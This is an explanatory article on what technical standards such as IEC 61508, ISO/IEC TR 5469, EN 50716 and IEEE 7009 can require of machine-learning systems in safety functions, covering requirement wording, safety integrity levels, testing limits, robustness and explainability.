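# Safe failure, robustness and explainability: what technical standards can require of AI systems

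## What a technical standard is and how it states a requirement

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements or guidance for products, processes or services. Some standards fix the shape of screw threads and plugs, and others specify what a machine must do when people's safety depends on it. Safety-related equipment has long had to go to a safe condition when something breaks, keep working when its surroundings change, and be open to inspection by someone who did not build it. Machine-learning systems fit these demands badly because their behaviour comes from data, not from an engineer's line-by-line instructions, and nobody can tell from their inner workings why they gave a particular output. What a standard can still require of them depends a good deal on the type of document and the wording of each requirement.

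### Who writes standards, and with what force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), both in Geneva, publish many of the international standards on safety and AI. ISO covers most industries, and IEC covers electrical and electronic equipment. Their members are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees. ISO and IEC share an AI subcommittee, SC 42, which wrote ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also publishes standards. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and the European Commission can ask them for standards that support EU law. NIST, a US government agency, publishes measurement methods and voluntary frameworks.

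Several of these bodies often publish the same text. CEN and CENELEC adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard, and BSI, the British national body, then issued it unchanged as *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023). A draft amendment to the standard from ISO/IEC (2025) adds terms for generative AI.

ISO and IEC publish several types of document, and not all of them are standards in the full sense. *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2021) sets out the drafting rules and distinguishes the types. An International Standard requires consensus and formal approval. A committee publishes a technical specification when it cannot reach that stage because support is lacking or the technology is still developing. A technical specification may contain requirements and may compete with another on the same subject, but it may not conflict with an existing International Standard. A technical report contains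 only information, such as a survey of the state of the art, and may not include requirements, recommendations or permissions.

A document's cover may not show this difference. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI in safety-related equipment, is a technical report. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national body, adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), under the heading "Indian Standard", but the new cover added no requirements. The ban on recommendations also explains some of the report's odd wording. For example, systems that go on learning during use "are considered very carefully before being used" in the more critical roles, where an engineer would expect "should be considered".

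Even a full standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. Under EU law, a maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the corresponding legal duties. But the notice in BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022) states that compliance with a British Standard "cannot confer immunity from legal obligations".

### "Shall", "should" and "may"

The verb in each provision of a standard shows how binding it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone who claims to conform must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. A maker can ignore every "should" in a standard and still truthfully claim to conform to it. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses possibility.

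The ISO/IEC drafting rules use "must" more narrowly than ordinary English does, only for constraints from outside the document, such as national conditions or laws of nature. One of their examples is that all fish must maintain a balance of salt and water in their bodies. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can* follows the same convention and also bars "will" from requirements.

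Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) warn that a judge hearing a claim for damages may conclude that a company knew the non-binding content of a standard and had to observe it. They advise committees to decide whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving the matter out.

### One demand in four forms

A committee that wants to prevent a given harm can write four kinds of requirement. A design requirement covers how makers build the product, a performance requirement covers what the product achieves when someone measures it, a process requirement covers how makers develop it, and a disclosure requirement covers what they have to tell others. The table uses invented figures to show how each kind would state the demand that a robot arm that packs boxes must not strike a person, and what work each leaves to an assessor. This work is called conformity assessment, and either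 the maker or an outside body may do it.

| Form | Wording | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A fence at least 2 m high shall enclose the full reach of the arm, and opening its gate shall cut power to the motors. | Measures the fence, opens the gate while the arm is running, and reads the wiring diagram. |
| Performance | When moving at 1.5 m/s with its rated load, the arm shall stop at least 100 mm short of a test dummy that enters its path at 1.6 m/s, in each of 200 trials run by the procedure in Annex A. | Runs the trials and measures the gap each time. |
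| Process | Before each release, the manufacturer shall list the ways in which the arm can strike a person, record a measure against each, and obtain the signature of an engineer from outside the design team. | Reads the list, checks the dates and the signature, and follows a sample of entries through to the test reports. |
| Disclosure | The instructions shall state the arm's reach, top speed and stopping distance, and the conditions in which it does not detect people. | Looks for each item in the instructions and compares the figures with the test reports. |

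Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules, standards writers should use the performance form whenever possible. In the rules' example of a table, "four wooden legs" is a design requirement, while stability and strength under a stated load are performance requirements. The performance form leaves engineers free to find better solutions. For the robot arm, the design requirement rules out any machine without a fence, including one that detects people with cameras and a neural network, while the performance requirement allows it and the assessor does not have to understand how the network works.

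The drawback of that freedom, as the same rules state, is that tests of performance can be complicated, costly and slow. They can also prove less than they seem to. Suppose the arm passes all 200 trials. If its true failure rate were 1.5 per cent, it would still pass all 200 about one time in twenty, since 0.985 to the power of 200 is roughly 0.05. So the result supports, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, only the claim that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such approaches end badly. To support a rate below one in a million, the assessor would need about three million trials without a failure, all independent and typical of real use. ISO and IEC forbid committees to specify a product's reliability when no known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time.

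When testing the finished product is not enough, committees can set requirements for how it is made. ISO and IEC usually leave manufacturing out of their requirements, but they allow exceptions for products such as pressure vessels, whose manufacture has to be inspected. Unlike a performance test, a check of the process can leave an assessor knowing little about how the arm behaves when a person walks up to it, even if every record is in order. A disclosure requirement protects people even less, because a machine that strikes people in dim light meets it as long as the instructions state that the machine does not detect people in dim light. Disclosure is useful to a buyer who can act on the information, for instance by lighting the room.

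### What makes a requirement testable

ISO and IEC allow only requirements that someone can verify objectively, and they ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because two honest assessors could disagree about them. A testable requirement has five parts. In the performance row of the table, the subject is the arm, and the conditions are its speed, its load and the dummy's approach. The measure is the gap between arm and dummy, the threshold is 100 mm in every trial, and the test method is the procedure in Annex A. If any part is missing, the result depends on the assessor. If the requirement didn't state the load, for example, a maker could test the arm empty, when it stops soonest.

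The other forms need the same parts, although some of the parts look different. In the process requirement, the subject is the manufacturer, the condition is the moment before a release, the measure is the share of listed hazards with a recorded countermeasure, the threshold is 100%, and the method is an inspection of records. Its weak point is the list, because an assessor can easily confirm that every listed hazard has a countermeasure but will find it much harder to confirm that the list is complete.

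### Safe states, fail-safe and fail-operational

Much of safety engineering concerns what happens after a fault. TR 5469 takes its terms for this from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which also sets levels for how reliably a protective function must work. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk. A safe state is a condition of the equipment in which the risk is tolerable, and a safety function achieves or maintains that state with respect to a specific hazardous event.

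Equipment is fail-safe if it goes to a safe state after a failure. A lift brake is a simple example. Springs press the brake closed, and an electromagnet holds it open while the lift runs. If the current fails, the magnet releases the brake, the springs close it and the car stops. The passengers are stuck, but that is a tolerable inconvenience. The design protects only against the failures its designers anticipated. For example, if the brake lining is worn, the brake may close but still slip.

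For an aircraft engine, "off" is a safe state on the ground but a dangerous one just after take-off, when switching off at the first sign of trouble would remove thrust as the crew most need it. Designers therefore duplicate equipment. Modern engines commonly have two electronic control channels, so that one can take over from the other, and an airliner with two engines can fly on with one. Equipment that continues to work after a failure, perhaps in reduced form, is called fail-operational. It costs more than a spring and, unlike the lift brake, needs a way to detect which channel has gone wrong.

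Failures are also harder to detect in learned software. The lift brake responds to a physical event, the loss of current. When a neural network mistakes a person for a shadow, the processor still works, the program runs as written, and the wrong answer arrives on time in the same format as a right one. IEC 61508 calls failures that result from design rather than wear *systematic failures*, and TR 5469 recounts that the spread of software had already shifted engineers' attention towards them. With conventional software, though, an engineer who finds such a failure can usually trace it to a line of code.

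### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Each unit of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the units of the next layer. To train a network that detects people, engineers start with random weights and feed in a photograph that someone has labelled "person" or "no person". The network produces a score, and a formula called the loss function turns the gap between score and label into a single number, the error. The training program then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the error and *η* is a small step size. After many such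 steps over a large collection of photographs, the network usually gives good scores on photographs that were not in the collection, even though no one has written down what a person looks like.

A trained neural network is a list of unlabelled numbers such as 0.037, often millions or billions of them. Each number contributes to the output for many different pictures, and each output depends on a great many numbers, so there is usually no single place where the network stores a rule like "two legs, upright, moving". ISO/IEC 22989 calls this an "implicit encoding of information" and contrasts it with symbolic AI, which uses explicitly defined rules. In conventional software, as TR 5469 explains, an engineer can trace back through the code to find how and why the program reached a decision, because another engineer wrote the reason into it. An engineer can also trace every multiplication in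 a neural network, but the trace doesn't explain the decision, which is why engineers call such a model opaque, or a black box. Size is part of the difficulty. TR 5469 adds that people can read small decision trees but can't understand ones as large as real applications require. Researchers can get partial evidence about a network's decision from pictures of its internal layers, or from tests that hide random parts of an input to find out which parts matter, but someone still has to judge how far to trust that evidence.

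### Robustness, explainability and transparency

ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, find the same idea in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a technical report on neural networks, and argue that it is too abstract to use. No product meets the definition literally, since no camera can detect people when a cloth covers its lens. A definition does not have to be testable, but a requirement that says only "the system shall be robust" is as vague as the definition. Tamponi and colleagues would make it specific by asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The answer to the first question is a measure of performance. The choice matters because measures conflict: a video filter for children should let nothing harmful through even if it blocks some harmless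 films, and a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. The answer to the second is a set of disturbances, such as blur, bad weather or deliberate manipulation. These answers supply two of the five parts of a testable requirement, the measure and the conditions. The committee still has to set a threshold and a test method.

Engineers do not agree on how robustness relates to reliability. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) points out that a draft of ISO/IEC 22989 treated reliability as part of robustness, while a draft of ISO/IEC 25059, on software quality, treated robustness as part of reliability. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) distinguishes global robustness, the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs, from local robustness, the extent to which similar inputs get equivalent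 responses. A detector that answers "no person" to every picture has perfect local robustness but never detects anyone. It would also satisfy the definition of "stability" in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which asks for invariant output under specified perturbations. That definition is far easier to test than "any circumstances", but it needs a separate requirement for accuracy.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines explainability as an AI system's ability to express important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. Transparency means that appropriate information about the system is available to the people with a stake in it. arc42, a reference site on software quality, lists what ISO/IEC 25059 counts as appropriate information, including components, design choices and assumptions. A system can have either property without the other. A company could be very transparent by publishing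 every weight of its network and still not explain any of the results, and a bank could tell an applicant which two facts weighed most against a loan while keeping its model secret.

Transparency can be written as a disclosure requirement, because an assessor can check a document for the listed items. Explainability is harder to assess because its definition has two parts that need different tests. An assessor can find out whether people understand an explanation by asking them, but has to examine the model to find out whether the factors the explanation names really drove the result. TR 5469 warns that a system may give a clear and coherent account of its decision that is inaccurate or incomplete, which an assessor would miss by testing only for understanding.

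## IEC 61508 and its advice against artificial intelligence in safety functions

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, grew out of an earlier dispute about technology that engineers found hard to inspect. Until the 1980s, industrial plants built the logic of their shutdown systems from electromechanical relays. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that when programmable controllers arrived, many safety engineers did not want them in that role. Engineers could follow a relay circuit, but a software fault might stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered it, and there was no accepted method for developing safety-critical software. IEC first published the standard in 1998 and revised it in 2010. Other committees have based standards for their own industries on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

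The standard has seven parts, and anyone who claims to conform has to follow the first four. Part 3, on software, contains a single line about artificial intelligence, and engineers interpret that line in different ways.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a measure of how reliably a safety function must work. Engineers derive it from the risk. Suppose the pressure in a gas tank would rise dangerously once in ten years, and the plant's owner can tolerate a burst no more than once in 5,000 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most one demand in 500. That is a probability of failure on demand of 0.002, which is in the band for SIL 2. IEC uses this probability for functions that act no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or all the time, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

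| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that engineers treat the control system as a black box when they set its SIL, so they can set one for a neural network just as they would for a relay. The difficulty is in showing that the network meets it.

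The bands apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn contact. IEC sets no failure rate for software, because software failures are systematic and recur whenever the same conditions return. Instead, part 3 has tables that list development techniques with a grade for each SIL: highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), not recommended (NR), or a dash where IEC has no advice for or against. For example, automated checks on the error-prone parts of a programming language have a dash at SIL 1 and SIL 2 but are graded HR from SIL 3 up. A SIL is therefore a performance requirement for hardware but mostly a set of process and design requirements for software.

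### What "not recommended" obliges a developer to do

Table A.2 of part 3 lists techniques for software architecture. One row reads "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", with a dash at SIL 1 and NR from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

A developer may still use a technique rated NR (not recommended), but should explain the reasons during safety planning, with reference to Annex C of part 3, and agree them with the assessor. For a highly recommended technique, the developer has to give reasons only for leaving it out. At SIL 4 the assessor has to come from an independent organisation, so the developer cannot settle the matter in-house.

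The reference to Annex C makes the explanation hard to write for a neural network. The annex lists properties that the software should have, and Lundteigen identifies four that are difficult to achieve with AI. The first is a correct specification, since a trained network's specification is only implicit in its training data. The second is freedom from design faults, which reviewers normally look for by reading the code. The third is being simple and easy to understand, which a network is not. The fourth is predictable behaviour, which is doubtful because the network may perform badly where its training data were sparse, and its performance may decline over time.

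### Fault correction or all AI?

Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, written by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, also takes the row to cover every kind of AI, but more accurately describes it as advice against using AI above SIL 1. On this broad reading, the words "fault correction" have almost no effect on what the row covers.

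The rest of the table suggests that they do. Nearby rows cover retrying an operation after a fault, graceful degradation and dynamic reconfiguration, which are all things a system does after something has gone wrong. Part 7 of the standard describes this AI as helping to forecast and correct faults and to support maintenance and supervision. It adds that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. This description fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s much better than a neural network trained on photographs. It is also favourable, and the Analog Devices engineer found some hope for AI in it.

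Braband and Schäbe therefore read the row narrowly, as advice against control systems that use AI to respond to their own faults, because such responses would make the systems unpredictable. On this reading, the advice does not cover a network that looks for people all day, since that is a feature of the system and not a reaction to a fault. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, two experts at a German institute for occupational safety, took a similar view in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They found no usable information in IEC 61508 on how to deal with AI.

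The narrow reading explains the text better, but it helps a developer very little. Even if the row does not apply, the network still has to satisfy the other tables and the properties in Annex C, and Braband and Schäbe accept that the standard requires a predictable system. The broad reading is wrong about the row, and Lundteigen's version also wrongly treats advice as a ban. However, the broad reading is still roughly right as a forecast of what happens to a neural network at SIL 2 or above.

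### The railway standards

The European railway software standard no longer has this ambiguity. The older version, EN 50128, used the words "Artificial Intelligence – Fault Correction", much as IEC 61508 does. Its successor, EN 50716 (CENELEC, *Railway Applications*, 2023), has "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" instead, and grades it NR (not recommended) at all four SILs, including SIL 1, where IEC 61508 has no advice. The row has a dash only for Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. The Slovak edition of EN 50716 set 30 October 2026 as the end date for EN 50128.

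The new wording caused a different misunderstanding, about whether the row also covers the tools programmers use. A draft amendment of April 2026, in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, limits the table to functions that run in the finished system. A signalling engineer could therefore use a language model to draft test cases for SIL 4 software, subject to the separate rules on tools, but a neural network inside the signalling software would still be NR.

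The drafters kept the NR because they thought it too early to relax it while railways lack mature and widely accepted ways to verify machine learning. They name four challenges and are not confident that any technique, existing or in development, can solve them. Training data may leave out situations that occur in practice. Testers cannot tell how much of a trained network their tests have covered, because they cannot analyse its structure. It is hard to check that a network has learned the right function, because it is used to generalise to cases nobody specified. Finally, small deliberate changes to an input can mislead a network that has learned correlations rather than causes. National committees had until 26 June 2026 to comment, and iTeh Standards lists publication for April 2027.

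### Why testing alone cannot settle it

If nobody can inspect how a network reaches its answers, a developer might hope to prove its reliability simply by running it. The reasoning is the same as for the robot arm's 200 trials, with hours in place of trials. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), and for 95 per cent confidence the test has to last until this falls to 0.05:

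e^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *λT* = ln 20 ≈ 3.

For a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3, *T* is about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 3,400 years. If the system fails once during the test, *T* rises to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours, or 5,400 years. With no failures, *T* is 34 years at the upper limit of SIL 1 and 34,000 years at that of SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure for SIL 4, 3 × 10⁸ hours, but for SIL 1 they ask for 3 × 10⁶ hours, ten times what the formula gives for the top of the band. They add that so many hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

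Running many copies at once shortens the wait. Ten thousand robots would collect 3 × 10⁷ hours in about four months. But those hours count only if the conditions resemble those in which the next robot will work and the software stays the same. If the maker retrains the network, the count starts again. A camera pointed at a deserted factory floor all night also adds hours to the total, but provides no evidence of how well it detects people. If people approach a robot ten times an hour, a rate of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allows one missed person in 10⁸ approaches, and the test needs about 3 × 10⁸ independent approaches.

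Functions that rarely have to act look much easier to test, because a developer could stage enough demands. Twenty-nine successful demands in a row are enough for the upper limit of SIL 1, and about 30,000 for that of SIL 4. But these functions exist for rare emergencies, and a staged emergency may differ from a real one in ways that affect how a network responds.

Conventional software could not pass the 3,400-year test either. IEC 61508 does not require it to, because developers can offer other evidence: a written specification, a design that they can trace back to it, and code that a second engineer has read. Much of that evidence is missing for a neural network, so developers have to rely more on statistical evidence.

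Braband and Schäbe accept this and propose treating the network's errors as random failures and giving them a share of the permitted failure probability. They test this on a simple classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured number. Each group's numbers follow a bell curve, and the classifier estimates the centre and width of both curves from samples. Calling a "left" object "right" is the dangerous error. A SIL 1 function may fail on one demand in ten, so they allow 0.05 for the hardware and 0.05 for the classifier. For the classifier, *α* + 2*γ* must not exceed that 0.05. Here *α* is the probability of the dangerous error, calculated from pessimistic estimates of the curves, and *γ* allows for the chance that even those estimates are too optimistic. They suggest 0.025 for *α* and 0.0125 for *γ*.

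The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assumed the bell curves. In a real application somebody would have to justify that assumption, and nobody knows the true distribution for a network that takes in millions of pixels. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge this and challenge other researchers to produce a safety argument for a classifier of points on a plane when the rule behind the points is unknown. Without one, they write, at least some kinds of AI are unusable in safety-related applications. For now they see two easier options: using AI only where an error cannot have critical consequences, or adding a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL that checks the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks them.

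### The classes and usage levels of TR 5469

ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or TR 5469, is a first attempt to fill the gap. AI experts wrote it with members of the group responsible for IEC 61508. Its central proposal is to classify each use of AI by the technology and its role in the equipment.

Technology belongs to Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It belongs to Class II if those standards are not enough but developers can identify further methods that achieve the necessary reduction in risk. It belongs to Class III if no such methods are known. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The program libraries that carry out a neural network's arithmetic are ordinary code and belong to Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

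The usage levels run from A1, where AI can make decisions within a safety-related system, to D, where it cannot affect safety. The table combines the levels with the classes and adds invented examples from a factory cell with a robot arm.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, able to decide automatically | A network stops the arm when it detects a person | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
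| A2 | In the safety-related system, unable to decide automatically | A network reports that a safety camera's lens is dirty | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learning tool generates the stopping logic | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decision | A network sorts photographs for the test engineers | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
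| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A network slows the arm near people, so that a separate scanner has to stop it less often | Existing standards | Additional requirements | No known method |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on an isolated computer counts finished boxes | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

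From A1 to C, ISO/IEC allow only systems that finish learning before use. At level D the AI may go on learning.

The Class II column is important, but it is the vaguest in the table. At every level from A1 to C, ISO/IEC call for an "appropriate set of requirements", which developers have to assemble from existing standards and the methods the report surveys. The table does not specify how much more evidence should be required for a network at A1 than for one at C.

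Steimers and Bömer, who reviewed the draft for KAN in 2022, made the more basic objection that the classes depend on whether a technology complies with existing or future safety standards, although the report exists because those standards do not deal with AI. The classes also leave out features of the technology itself, such as its complexity, and the usage levels leave out how dangerous the whole machine is. A network that stops a toy train and one that stops a steel press could both be A1, Class II. They thought the report's later list of risk factors, which includes explainability and the complexity of the surroundings, would be a better basis for the classes.

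### Classifying a network that detects people

Suppose a neural network detects people near a robot arm and is the only thing that stops the arm when someone comes too close. ISO/IEC analyse a similar case, a driverless truck that moves materials around a warehouse. A neural network estimates the distance to everything in the truck's camera images. Conventional software turns these estimates into a three-dimensional view, checks it for anything too close, and stops the motor if it finds something. ISO/IEC put the network at A1 because it takes part in a safety function and can act without a human decision. They put it in Class II because they could name methods for each property they wanted it to have, such as verifiability. The network on the robot arm would be A1, Class II for the same reasons.

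A developer can put a network in Class II by finding methods to apply, and still have no evidence that those methods bring it to SIL 2. The worked case, for example, lists test plans and stopping criteria fixed in advance for deciding when verification of the truck's network is complete, but it gives no figure for either.

Now suppose the engineers fit a laser scanner that cuts the motor's power whenever anything enters a marked zone. The network only plans the arm's movements and slows them when people are near. The SIL now applies to the scanner, which assessors already know how to check, and the network is outside the safety function. The network still influences how often the scanner has to act, which is ISO/IEC's example of level C. The risk analysis has to allow for this, because a faulty network could swing the arm towards people and make the scanner act far more often than its designers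 assumed. To reach level D, the engineers would have to show that nothing the network does can affect the scanner's task.

This arrangement is the second of Braband and Schäbe's two options, and TR 5469 also describes monitors and backup controllers for this purpose. It reduces performance because a simple scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet. The arm stops for both, and the factory loses part of the benefit for which it bought the network.

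### Five problems of verification

A developer who keeps the network inside the safety function has to verify it, and ISO/IEC describe five problems in doing so. The most basic is that no specification exists beforehand, and the choice of training data and loss function takes its place. An assessor who wants to know how the robot arm's network should treat a crouching worker may find a few hundred photographs of crouching workers but no written requirement to test the network against.

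Engineers also cannot separate one part of the network's behaviour from another. In conventional safety software, they match each hazard with a countermeasure and test that countermeasure separately. If the network misses people carrying large boxes, engineers can add pictures of such people and retrain it, but this changes weights that the network also uses to detect everyone else. It may then start to miss people in dark clothing, so the engineers have to repeat the tests for all the other hazards after each correction.

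Test coverage is also of limited use for neural networks. Engineers usually test software against both the structure of the problem and the structure of the code, which correspond to some degree in a conventional program. A rule for a closed gate, for example, has its own branch in the code, and a coverage tool shows whether any test has reached it. Neural networks typically have no such branches, so processing a single photograph can run nearly every line of the program, and the tool would then show close to 100 per cent coverage after one test.

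A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, but its results look random to an observer because nobody can predict which small difference between two pictures will change the answer. This makes tests that rely on knowledge of a program's internal workings less useful. The surroundings also change after testing. The factory may buy new lamps or issue new uniforms, and the pictures drift away from the training data. Retraining can correct the drift, but every update to safety-related software needs its own assessment, which developers have to plan for from the start.

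ISO/IEC's main answer is to examine how developers built the network. Starting from the hazard analysis, this examination would check whether the data contain every dangerous situation identified, whether the test data cover the reasonable variations of each, and whether those data are numerous and diverse enough. Robustness tests would then check whether the network's answers remain stable when an input varies in ways a person would consider unimportant. Separate teams for training and testing help to reveal a network that has merely memorised its examples. These checks give an assessor something definite to inspect, but they share the weakness of the process requirement for the robot arm, because an incomplete list of hazards leads to incomplete data.

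ISO/IEC also check each technique in the software tables of IEC 61508 to see whether it still works for AI. Many still work for the ordinary code around a neural network. Coding standards suit the program libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal proof is possible for some parts of an application but hardly possible for the whole. Limits on software module size make sense only if engineers count the network's nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code.

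### How much explanation to demand

Explanation would solve several of these problems. ISO/IEC reason that if engineers could fully explain a network's behaviour, they could in theory treat it as Class I and assess it under existing standards. They could also extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as conventional software.

For now, ISO/IEC consider it impractical to enforce sufficient explanation for every Class II system. Engineers can make heat maps of the internal nodes that contributed to a decision, which are useful when a network does something its developers did not intend. If a heat map shows that a robot arm's network reacts to yellow vests and ignores the people wearing them, the developers have found a serious fault. A heat map that shows the network reacting to people proves much less, because unexplained layers may still produce the wrong output.

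ISO/IEC suggest a documented evaluation, in proportion to the risk, of how far people can interpret the model. It would consider whether enough information is available, whether the intended reader understands it, and whether it is correct, complete and reproducible. That reader may be a developer, a member of a rescue crew or a bystander, and each needs different information. Requiring more explanation can also make the decisions worse, because current methods produce explanations of reasonable length only for models that contain limited information. Even if nobody understands the network in advance, investigators can study what it did after an accident by replaying its inputs, provided the machine recorded them.

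### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, argues that TR 5469 assumes a view of AI that leaves out some of AI's oldest safety-critical uses. In the passage he quotes, a "model" holds knowledge and an "algorithm" uses it, for example to make a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle that conventional software consults. On this view, engineers can often assess the algorithm under IEC 61508 and need new methods only for the model.

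Ladkin's counterexample is adaptive control. In the early 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter in which a neural network adjusted the commands to the control surfaces and engines, partly so that the pilot could still steer after damage. Such a controller outputs commands to the machinery, not predictions, so a wrong output can cause harm directly. The learned component is also the one that pursues the system's goals, so engineers cannot separate the two and treat one as ordinary software. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers.

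ISO/IEC do not appear to have replied in print, but their published text differs from the passage Ladkin quotes, which seems to come from a draft. In the published version, the parameters contain the knowledge and the model computes an output from the parameters and the inputs. A neural controller fits that description well enough, so part of the objection no longer applies, but the part about adaptation still does. An adaptive controller may keep learning in use, and ISO/IEC's table permits that only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function, so they offer no route to approval for a network that steers the aircraft while it is still learning.

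Ladkin wants assessors to concentrate on whether a system is accurate in the cases that can lead to a hazard, and whether it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies its answer. He also wants a network to behave the same way regardless of the order of its training examples, but researchers have found that networks do not always do so. A committee could quite easily turn this last idea into a test in which the network is trained several times on the same data in different orders and the answers are compared.

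### TS 22440 and the next edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC's successor to the report is TS 22440, a technical specification that a joint group from ISO/IEC's AI subcommittee and IEC's functional safety subcommittee is writing. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, describe it as the step from providing information to setting requirements, and expect certification bodies to ask for such documents whatever their formal status. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, part 2 will give guidance on AI inside safety functions, on conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and on AI as a tool for designing, developing and verifying safety functions. Part 3 will contain examples. Comments on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to its entry in the Serbian standards catalogue (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*), so it still needed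 formal approval at that point.

The future of the entry in IEC 61508 is less clear. In 2022 Steimers and Bömer wrote that the revision then under way made no provision for AI. Two years later, ISO/IEC stated in TR 5469 that the entry was under review for future editions, in line with the work of the AI subcommittee, but did not say whether it would be deleted, narrowed or given a reference to TS 22440. In July 2026 Lundteigen still described the 2010 edition as the current one, with the entry in place. Myklebust and colleagues note that leadership of the committees has passed from consultants to large companies, with convenors from Siemens and the AI chip maker Nvidia for IEC 61508 and from Nvidia for TR 5469. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in making it possible to use neural networks in safety functions, and it has the engineers to work out how.

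In the meantime, a developer who wants to use a neural network in a SIL 2 function has to write down the reasons and persuade an assessor. Myklebust and colleagues, who call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated", recommend a safety case for this. A safety case is a structured argument, like one made in a court of law, that links each safety claim to evidence and addresses what might defeat the claim. For the robot arm, it would have to cover data selection, training and monitoring after installation, which have no phases of their own in existing functional safety standards.

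## IEEE 7009 and the design of systems that fail safely

IEEE 7009-2024 is a standard for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. One such mechanism is the simple conventional checker that Braband and Schäbe would put beside a neural network. IEEE first planned the standard as a way to grade how safely a machine fails.

### The promised scale

IEEE authorised the project on 15 June 2017, as part of a series on the ethics of autonomous systems. The project authorisation, IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), states that a system that keeps running after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, so developers and operators need clear technical criteria for ending a failed operation safely. IEEE planned to include methods for testing systems and certifying how safely they fail, "on a scale from weak to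 strong", along with advice for developers whose systems did badly. An announcement carried by IP-Watch (2017) repeated these plans that November. Such a scale would have let a buyer compare how safely two warehouse trucks fail, and let a regulator set a minimum grade.

IEEE planned to finish the standard in October 2019 but did not approve it until May 2024, and published it on 5 July. The scope in IEEE (2024) is identical to the 2017 scope except that it omits the sentence about measuring, testing and certifying. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, a short introduction to the standard's evidence base, Wallace calls the result a "requirement-based framework" for design and does not mention a scale either. Wallace chairs the working group and would probably have mentioned one, so IEEE appears to have dropped the scale. A maker that conforms to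 IEEE 7009 would then have no grade to show that its truck fails more safely than a rival's.

IEEE 7009 may lack a single scale because its subject is so broad. In *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021), members of the working group traced failures to environmental stress, worn components and a system's inadequate model of its surroundings. They worked through one use case from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. A single scale would have had to cover all of these, although a safe failure for a drone has little in common with a safe failure for a machine that can switch off.

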